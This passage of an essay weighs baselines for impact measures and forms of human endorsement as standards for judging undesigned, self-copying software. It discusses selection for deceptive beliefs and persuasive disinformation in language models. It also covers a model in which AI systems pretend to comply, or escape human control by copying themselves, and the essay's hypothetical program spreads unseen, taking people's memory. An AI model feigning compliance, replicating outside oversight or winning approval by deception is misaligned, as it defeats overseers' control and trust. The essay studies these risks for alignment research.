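The lack of an agent matters more if people use the measure as a penalty, since a penalty changes a population only if it affects which variants get copied. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies of an agent that must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. In an environment that rewards only the task, selection favours copies that always choose the task. A penalty recorded only in the administrators' notes would similarly have no effect on the copying program.

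"Doing nothing" is ambiguous here. For Krakovna and colleagues, it has the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. The administrators could pause every copy, but a paused program might keep its memory. They could delete the copies, which would free that memory. They could also imagine that the program had never run, in which case other software would have taken up the memory. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that doing nothing is usually well defined in toy environments but not in the real world.

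### Three answers for one program

Suppose the lineage held 100 units of memory when the administrators' records began. It holds 400 now and will hold 420 after the next round of copying. If it had never run, other software would be using 300 of those 420 units and the rest would be free.

| Baseline | Units in use under the baseline | Change when the lineage holds 420 |
|---|---|---|
| The start of the records | 100 | 320 |
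| The present | 400 | 20 |
| The world without the lineage | 300 | 120 |

If the administrators allow a change of up to 200 units, the lineage exceeds the limit only when they measure the change from the start. If they allow 100, it also exceeds the limit when they compare the world with how it would have been without the lineage. They therefore have to choose a baseline before they look at the figures, or they could pick the one that gives the verdict they want.

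If the baseline is the starting state, a system is held responsible for changes that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Agents penalised for departing from the starting state took the dish off the belt, because some states would be out of reach once the customer ate it. In the university, other software would have filled much of the memory anyway, so 320 overstates the lineage's effect. The starting date is also arbitrary. If the records had gone back to the original fragment of code, the change would be close to 420.

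The present corresponds to the stepwise inaction baseline, where researchers compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna's and Turner's teams both preferred it because an agent may undo its own good work if it is compared with a world where it had never acted. In another simulation, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back because it would have broken if the agent had never acted.

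But this baseline includes the continuing effects of a system's earlier actions. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a car that has accelerated towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. By then, doing nothing means hitting the pedestrian, so the car gets no further penalty for driving on and would probably get one for braking. The copying program has the same problem. A lineage that grew by 20 units a round would go from 100 to 400 in 15 rounds without ever exceeding a limit of 25 per round. If gains in free memory also counted as changes, as they could under Turner's measure, a variant that released 100 units would have a larger impact than one that took 20 more.

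The world without the lineage is the best baseline for judging the copying program. Of the three baselines, only this one excludes what would have happened anyway while including everything that has built up over time. The main objection to it is that an agent will put the vase back to reduce its penalty, but nobody is penalising the copying program. The objection would apply if the administrators started deleting copies with high scores, because selection would then favour any trick that lowered the score.

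This baseline has two drawbacks. The administrators can't observe the 300 figure, so they would have to estimate it, perhaps from similar computers that the program never reached. They must also decide whether to imagine a world without the lineage or one without the whole program. Suppose rival lineages of the same program would have taken 250 of the 300 units, and those 250 would have stayed free if the program had never existed. The lineage then accounts for 120 of the 420 units, while the program as a whole accounts for 370. Such differences are common under selection because when one variant is missing, another often takes its place.

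Even a well-estimated baseline doesn't establish what people are entitled to. In a reply to a comment on the post, Vika explains that the baseline is meant to show what happens by default, not what should happen. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so a stepwise comparison wouldn't penalise it for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if other software would have crashed the university's machines anyway, the copying program might not be penalised at all for the jobs it caused to fail.

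### Empty rooms and crowded ecosystems

Researchers who evolve robots have rarely had to deal with side effects. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, explains that their simulations usually contain only what the task requires, such as walls, a light switch or tokens to collect. A richer world would be harder to model, slower to run and often irrelevant to the research question. In the simpler simulations, side effects are "often impossible by definition", because the robot can't damage itself or anything else that matters.

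A perfect side-effect score in such a simulation is therefore no evidence that a robot is safe. If the simulation contains nothing to break, a variant that would smash through anything in its path scores the same as a careful one, so selection does not favour the careful one. Tests on physical robots often miss the difference too, because experimenters tend to build test rooms as bare as the simulated one and supervise the robot closely.

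Lehman expects this to change as people put evolved robots to work in places like offices. He suggests adding things to the simulations that a robot could damage, penalising changes to the environment, or having people help choose which robots to breed. But people get bored and tired, so the last approach would need many of them or a model that predicts their choices. The problem is more urgent when evolution takes place in the physical world, where even the first, clumsiest variants can hurt someone.

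Lehman also points out that evolution has sometimes limited side effects without a designer, through collaboration among social animals and between species that benefit each other. But Lo and Zhao's model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* suggests that selection favours such restraint only when the benefits return to those who show it.

Introducing an evolved creature into an existing ecosystem can have harmful side effects. People released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, but according to Ecoffet and colleagues, the toads caused ecological havoc and had no effect on the pest. "Killer bees" also came from an attempt to increase honey production. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should be humble about predicting what an intervention in a complex ecology will do.

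The release didn't achieve what people intended, and it did a great deal of damage that they hadn't considered. Only the first of these failures depends on the intention. The damage would have been just as bad if the toads had arrived on a drifting log. That damage counts as a failure under a side-effect norm but not under a standard of fitness or function, since the toads were surviving and reproducing as their ancestors had.

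The size of the cane toads' impact also depends on the baseline. The change is enormous compared with an Australia that never had them. If the baseline is Australia today, one more generation of toads changes little and eradicating them would be a major disruption, but few people would accept that as a reason to leave them alone.

### Choosing what to protect

Even with an agreed baseline, the figure of 120 units depends on the administrators' choice to count memory in use, no matter who uses it. If the other 300 units would have run people's jobs, the lineage has deprived people of all 420, including 120 that would have been spare. If another stray program would have used the 300, people have lost only the 120.

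The administrators must also decide whose options to measure. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, and instead gives priority to a limit on harm to those the agent affects. In the case of the copying program, suppose a researcher's overnight job needs memory that the program holds. If we treat the program as an agent that could release the memory, it can still reach the state in which the job runs, but the researcher, who has never heard of the program, cannot. Turner acknowledges a related limit in the comments on Krakovna's post. An agent that broke vases on the other side of the planet would incur no penalty, because the loss would never affect what the agent itself could achieve.

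All these choices seem to bring human values back into a standard that was supposed to do without them. Stuart Armstrong makes this objection with a thought experiment in *Reversible changes* (2019). A robot can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it on the way. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the damage by refilling the bucket. If someone had balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, the damage is hard to undo. If the water came from the last bath of somebody's late husband, the damage is permanent.

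The robot's movements are identical in all three cases, so they can't show which case it is in. It can't simply avoid the bucket either, because almost every action is irreversible in some respect, and a robot that avoided every change somebody might mind would never move.

The success of Turner's random goals seems to count against this objection. One commenter on Armstrong's post, michaelcohen, argues that a salt mixture expensive to replace would be useful for many goals, so spilling it would reduce the agent's ability to pursue them and incur a larger penalty, without any information about human preferences. This is plausible for widely useful things, but it doesn't work for the husband's bathwater, which is useful for almost nothing and matters only to the person who kept it. The gridworlds may also make random goals look better than they are, since researchers had already chosen the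 few objects in them.

Krakovna accepts much of the objection. She said on AXRP that a measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. But in the comments on Armstrong's post, she replied that a measure that depends on human values is still worthwhile if it needs less information about preferences than learning human values in general. For example, people could give some states more weight than others, or researchers could infer preferences from how people have already arranged the world. Armstrong agrees that a measure needs some human preferences but not all of them, since people with very different values can agree about what counts as low impact.

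This reply is stronger for undesigned systems than for designed ones. A standard for the copying program can draw on people's values, even though it can't draw on anyone's intentions for the program. The people in the slowed departments valued their results before they knew the program existed, and they never intended it to do anything. The administrators could forbid any program to make a running job fail for lack of memory when the job would have finished without that program. They would need to know that people want their jobs to finish, but they wouldn't need a full account of what the copying program ought to do. Staff who disagreed about nearly everything else could accept the rule.

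The rule helps less when the same effect benefits some people and harms others, as the stored results do. Relative reachability, as Krakovna and colleagues define it, ignores the benefit. If people chose each department's work as one of the goals, Turner's measure would count the benefit as a further change and add it to the damage. Neither measure can show whether the faster work is worth the slower jobs. That depends on how much weight each department's work gets and who has the authority to set the weights.

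## Human endorsement of the process or its results

Asking people what they would accept is one way to weigh one department's gain against the others' losses. People often come to approve of things they never planned, so their endorsement might serve as a standard for systems that nobody intended.

People could endorse such a system in three ways. They could approve of the selection process beforehand and accept whatever it produces. They could keep the power to change or stop the process while it runs. Or they might approve of the results if they knew enough about them and thought carefully, even if nobody ever asks them. A system can have one kind of endorsement without the others. For example, a town might vote to release a predator that eats rats, find that it can't recapture the animals, and regret the vote after learning that they also eat species the town wants to protect.

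### Breeding pictures

Interactive evolution, in which people choose the parents of each generation, combines the first two kinds of endorsement. The best-known example is Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. Each picture came from a small neural network that calculated the colour of every point from its position. Visitors saw 15 pictures and picked the ones they liked, and the software altered or combined the networks behind those picks to produce 15 new pictures. Visitors could publish a result for others to continue from. According to *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017), there was no target picture, and many people with different motives often contributed to a long lineage.

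Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, was breeding pictures from one that looked like an alien face when he got one that looked like a car. Lehman and colleagues report that this surprise gave him the idea for novelty search. Stanley had chosen the parents and liked the result, but he had never intended to make a car.

Having a target might even have prevented such finds. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes a skull that visitors reached in 74 generations and a butterfly that took 90. When researchers made these pictures the explicit goal of an automated search, the same evolutionary algorithm couldn't find them again.

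Because people tire of choosing, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences to guide the search. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) uses human feedback to steer a search for variety. For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's visitors with AI models that can interpret images. They judged the resulting collection less varied and evocative than the human one. With the default settings, it covered about the same range of visual forms as random selection (0.614 against 0.612 on their measure), although its pictures came closer to recognisable objects.

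Nobody had trained these models on the visitors' choices, so this wasn't a direct test of learned preferences. It does show that a lineage can evolve differently when a plausible substitute replaces human choice. A substitute also changes what people have endorsed, from each parent to the model that chooses the parents.

### The power to stop a process

People can control copying without choosing every parent. They might let a population evolve freely and step in only when they dislike the result, as the university's administrators plan to do. Ecoffet and colleagues find some encouragement in animal breeding, where people tamed foxes within 30 generations even though the foxes' ancestors had evolved without any human purpose.

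But people can have the power to stop something without approving of it. The university's staff could have switched off their machines at any time while the copying program was spreading. They left them on because they didn't know it was there. Control counts as endorsement only if people know what they are allowing and can stop it without losing more than they can bear.

### What people would want on reflection

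The third proposal is based on what people would approve of if they were better informed. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a version of it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Suppose a woman can take one of two boxes and wants the diamond in one of them. She picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, she wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this her volition.

Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and were more like the people they hope to be. Under his proposal, the AI should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. The proposal was for a machine that people would build, but it can also serve as a standard for systems that nobody built. By that standard, a system is misaligned if people would reject it under those idealized conditions.

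Ideal-adviser theories in philosophy apply similar reasoning to what is good for one person. Peter Railton's example is a dehydrated traveller who craves milk, which will make him feel worse. A fully informed version of him, acting as his adviser, would want him to drink clear fluids instead. The adviser considers what to want for the actual traveller, so it would want him to carry a map even if it knew every street and didn't need one itself.

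Applying this to the copying program means asking what a researcher would want if she knew how it affected her work and everyone else's. She doesn't need to have heard of the program, and nobody needs to have intended anything by it.

### Selection for winning approval

The first objection is that when approval decides what gets copied, selection favours whatever wins approval, whether or not it deserves to. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (April 2026) explores this by simulating a population of models, each with a set of "beliefs". Every belief has an alignment signal, which is how well it does with evaluators, and a true value, which is how much good it does. Each model's test score is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions bring out. Models with higher scores leave more copies, and true value has no effect on copying.

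A deceptive belief is one with a positive signal and a negative true value. If both quantities follow standard bell curves with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

This is 25% when approval and value are unrelated, and still about 10% when ρ is 0.8.

The simplest version had 50 runs at each setting. With no correlation, the deceptive share ended at 34.7% on average. Selection had removed beliefs that scored badly, but it could not separate the harmful ones from the rest. With perfect correlation, the deceptive share fell to zero, and average true value rose from −0.028 to 0.398. The average test score stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43, so an evaluator who saw only the scores couldn't have told the two populations apart.

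Another version drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of them, 31.8% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. This increase probably exaggerates the effect of selection, because some beliefs in the neutral cluster also score well and do slight harm.

The simulation also tested remedies. Revising the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060 when used alone. Improving the evaluators cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with mutation worked best, cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points and raising true value by 0.122. Test scores stayed level, although the paper's conclusion reports an improvement.

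These results follow from an assumed gap between approval and value. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for such a gap in language models. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model simulated an audience of 20 people, who chose between two messages at a time, and El and Zou trained each model to imitate the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained each model to predict what the audience thought of the messages. The table gives some results of the second method, in which a separate model judged which messages were harmful.

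| Model and task | Win rate against its earlier self | Type of harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Some of the increases were small, and the last row of the table shows that winning approval doesn't always require more falsehood. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its ability to win approval carried over from the simulated audience.

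The audience in El and Zou's experiment saw only the messages. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description, and a customer who reads only the pitch can't object to the addition. The experiment selected among messages, not among lineages of models, but lineages that depend on uninformed approval would face the same pressure.

Control over copying has a similar weakness. Lo and Zhao model people who penalise AI systems that put their own replication first. The penalty π is the fraction of offspring that such a system loses if people catch it, and people misjudge a system with probability ε. A system loses a fraction c of its offspring by complying, c_D by pretending to comply, and c_E by copying itself outside human control. The table uses their example, in which c and ε are 0.1, c_D is 0.15 and c_E is 0.2.

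| Response to control | Relative growth | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 − (1 − ε)π | **0.910** | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Complies | (1 − c)(1 − επ) | 0.891 | **0.873** | 0.819 |
| Pretends | 1 − c_D | 0.850 | 0.850 | **0.850** |
| Escapes | 1 − c_E | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Real compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. A weaker penalty doesn't outweigh what systems lose by complying. Under a harsher one, systems that really comply lose too much when people misjudge them, whereas systems that only pretend to comply are never penalised. If systems lose less by pretending than by complying, no penalty favours compliance.

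Better evaluation reduces this problem for the first two kinds of endorsement but doesn't remove it as long as approval affects copying. The third kind is less vulnerable, because a customer who knew what the watch case was made of wouldn't approve of the false pitch, and a variant gains no copies from what people would think if they knew more. But if somebody trained a model to estimate people's reflective approval and used its estimates to choose what to copy, selection would favour variants that exploit the model's mistakes.

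### An approved process with an unwelcome result

People can also endorse a process and dislike its results, as happened with the breeding that led to "killer bees". Choosing every parent offers some protection. In Earle and colleagues' version of Picbreeder, each new set of pictures includes a copy of the parent, so the chooser can always decline a change. But this protects only against changes the chooser can see. In *Biomaker CA* (2023), researchers bred a simulated plant by repeatedly picking their favourite offspring, then moved it to a larger world where, somewhat to their surprise, it never died out. They were pleased that it survived, but a breeder using the same method could be just as surprised to have produced a weed.

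Endorsing a search beforehand can make it legitimate to run the search, but it doesn't make the products aligned. A defender of prior endorsement could compare the process to an election, in which a voter can accept the winner because the vote was fair, even if she thinks the winner will be a disaster. The fair vote gives her a reason to respect the result, but it doesn't make the winner's policies match her values.

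Another reply is that people have control because they can stop the process when it goes wrong. This works only if they notice in time and the damage is reversible. Müller and colleagues therefore appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

Human control also has to last. Lo and Zhao consider what happens when it ends and people help all AI systems equally. If alignment reduces offspring by 5% and AI systems go through 50 generations for each human generation, the ratio of a fully aligned type to a self-directed type falls to about 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, of its starting value within one human generation. This assumes that failures affecting all the systems at once are rare. Approval given while people were in control would then be out of date, like an expired alignment certificate.

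Reflective endorsement judges the result itself, but it still faces the objection because reflection is also a process, and its outcome might appal the person who began it. Someone who thought a thousand times faster for a century might reach conclusions that her present self would find monstrous or incomprehensible. Yudkowsky worried about this distance between people's present wishes and their extrapolated ones. A more modest idealisation, which only corrects factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, is safer because people can usually follow the steps and say whether they accept them.

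### Whose endorsement counts

People disagree, so somebody must decide whose approval matters. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that this decision is part of alignment. A system can have a well-specified objective and be easy to inspect, yet serve one group at another's expense. In predictive policing, LaCroix's example, the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the system.

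Suppose 40 people work in the department that gains from the copying program and 200 work in those that lose. If everyone votes in their own interest, a majority rejects the program. If endorsement and rejection both have to be unanimous, the group does neither.

Yudkowsky replies that we should count everyone and act only where their extrapolated wishes agree. Reflection may well produce some agreement. People in the first department might not know that their fast machines made colleagues lose a week's results, and on finding out, many would probably accept slower ones. But two groups that know all the same facts may still care about different things, and someone must also decide whether animals or future people count. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) includes the preferences of all beings that matter morally among the possible targets for alignment.

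When people still disagree after reflection, it is more accurate to say that the system is aligned with one group's considered wishes and misaligned with another's than to give a single verdict. It is also more informative than an average, which doesn't show who loses. Such disagreement is a problem for all three kinds of endorsement, and reflection can only reduce it.

### Values that also evolved

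The last objection is that human values are themselves products of selection. If people approve of things because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce, human endorsement might be no better a standard than fitness.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad explain it with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. The argument about values has the same form:

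1. Natural selection significantly shaped our values.
2. Natural selection doesn't track moral truth.
3. Therefore, our values are unjustified.

Some versions apply only to particular values, such as favouring humans over other animals. Others apply to all of morality. Sharon Street, for example, argues that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolved values matched those truths. On the most ambitious version, people also have no way to correct the error. If that is right, they can't make a reasonable guess about which values AI should have. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial. They think the arguments matter anyway, partly because a capable AI might change its values in response to one, whether or not it is sound.

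The usual reply is that a value's origin doesn't settle its worth. The person who took the pill could confirm in a botany book that one species of baobab grows wild in Australia. Values are harder to check, because any check relies on other values. Still, people can learn what their values lead to, listen to those affected and look for inconsistencies. Many people have rejected an inherited preference for their own group in this way. Some critics also object that debunking would discredit too much, since other human beliefs have evolutionary origins.

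Street favours another reply, that moral truths depend on people's attitudes. If so, there is no independent truth that evolved beliefs could fail to match, just as nobody can debunk the rules of etiquette by showing that they might have been different. Dale and Saad warn that this doesn't protect every value. A person might believe that wasting food is always wrong, but give up the belief after learning how it evolved. That seems to me an example of reflective endorsement working rather than a problem for it, because full information includes information about where one's values came from. The first two kinds of endorsement instead rely on what people approve of at the time, and so on any biases they haven't examined.

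Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when a large majority, or all, of its members agree. They imagine a parliament of three copies of GPT-4. One is a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on welfare, another believes in moral duties, and the third follows common sense. Researchers give all three invented evidence that humans came to believe early death is bad for reasons unconnected with moral truth. The members then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. If the decision must be unanimous, a single vote against blocks it. Dale and Saad hope that a bad argument that persuades one member will fail to persuade another, so that the parliament's mistakes are mostly failures to act, which people can correct later.

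The design is sensible where waiting is safe, though Dale and Saad acknowledge that it doesn't suit combat or motorway driving. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, however differently people instruct them. Nor would the design be neutral about the copying program, because if the members had to agree before anyone could delete the program, it would continue to occupy the memory whenever they disagreed.

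### A lineage that nobody could endorse

Reflective endorsement withstands the four objections best. It discounts approval that a system wins by deception, applies directly to the result, and allows people to consider where their values came from. It doesn't resolve deep disagreements, so anyone who uses it must say whose views count. They must also specify beforehand what those people would know and how far to idealise them. Even then, they can only estimate the answer, by informing those affected, giving them time to think and asking them.

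The first two kinds of endorsement are of little use for judging undiscovered lineages. None of these lineages count as aligned if alignment requires actual approval, and all of them do if it requires only that nobody has objected. Reflective endorsement can separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones. Informed staff would presumably reject a variant of the copying program that makes their jobs fail, and accept one that uses only spare memory and gives it back on request. These verdicts would hold even if both variants had disappeared before anyone found them.

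Informed people might have no view about some lineages. If the program had evolved on forgotten computers in a sealed bunker, using power that nobody else could use, the staff might learn everything about it and still have no reason to welcome it or object to it. It would then be neither aligned nor misaligned with what they want.
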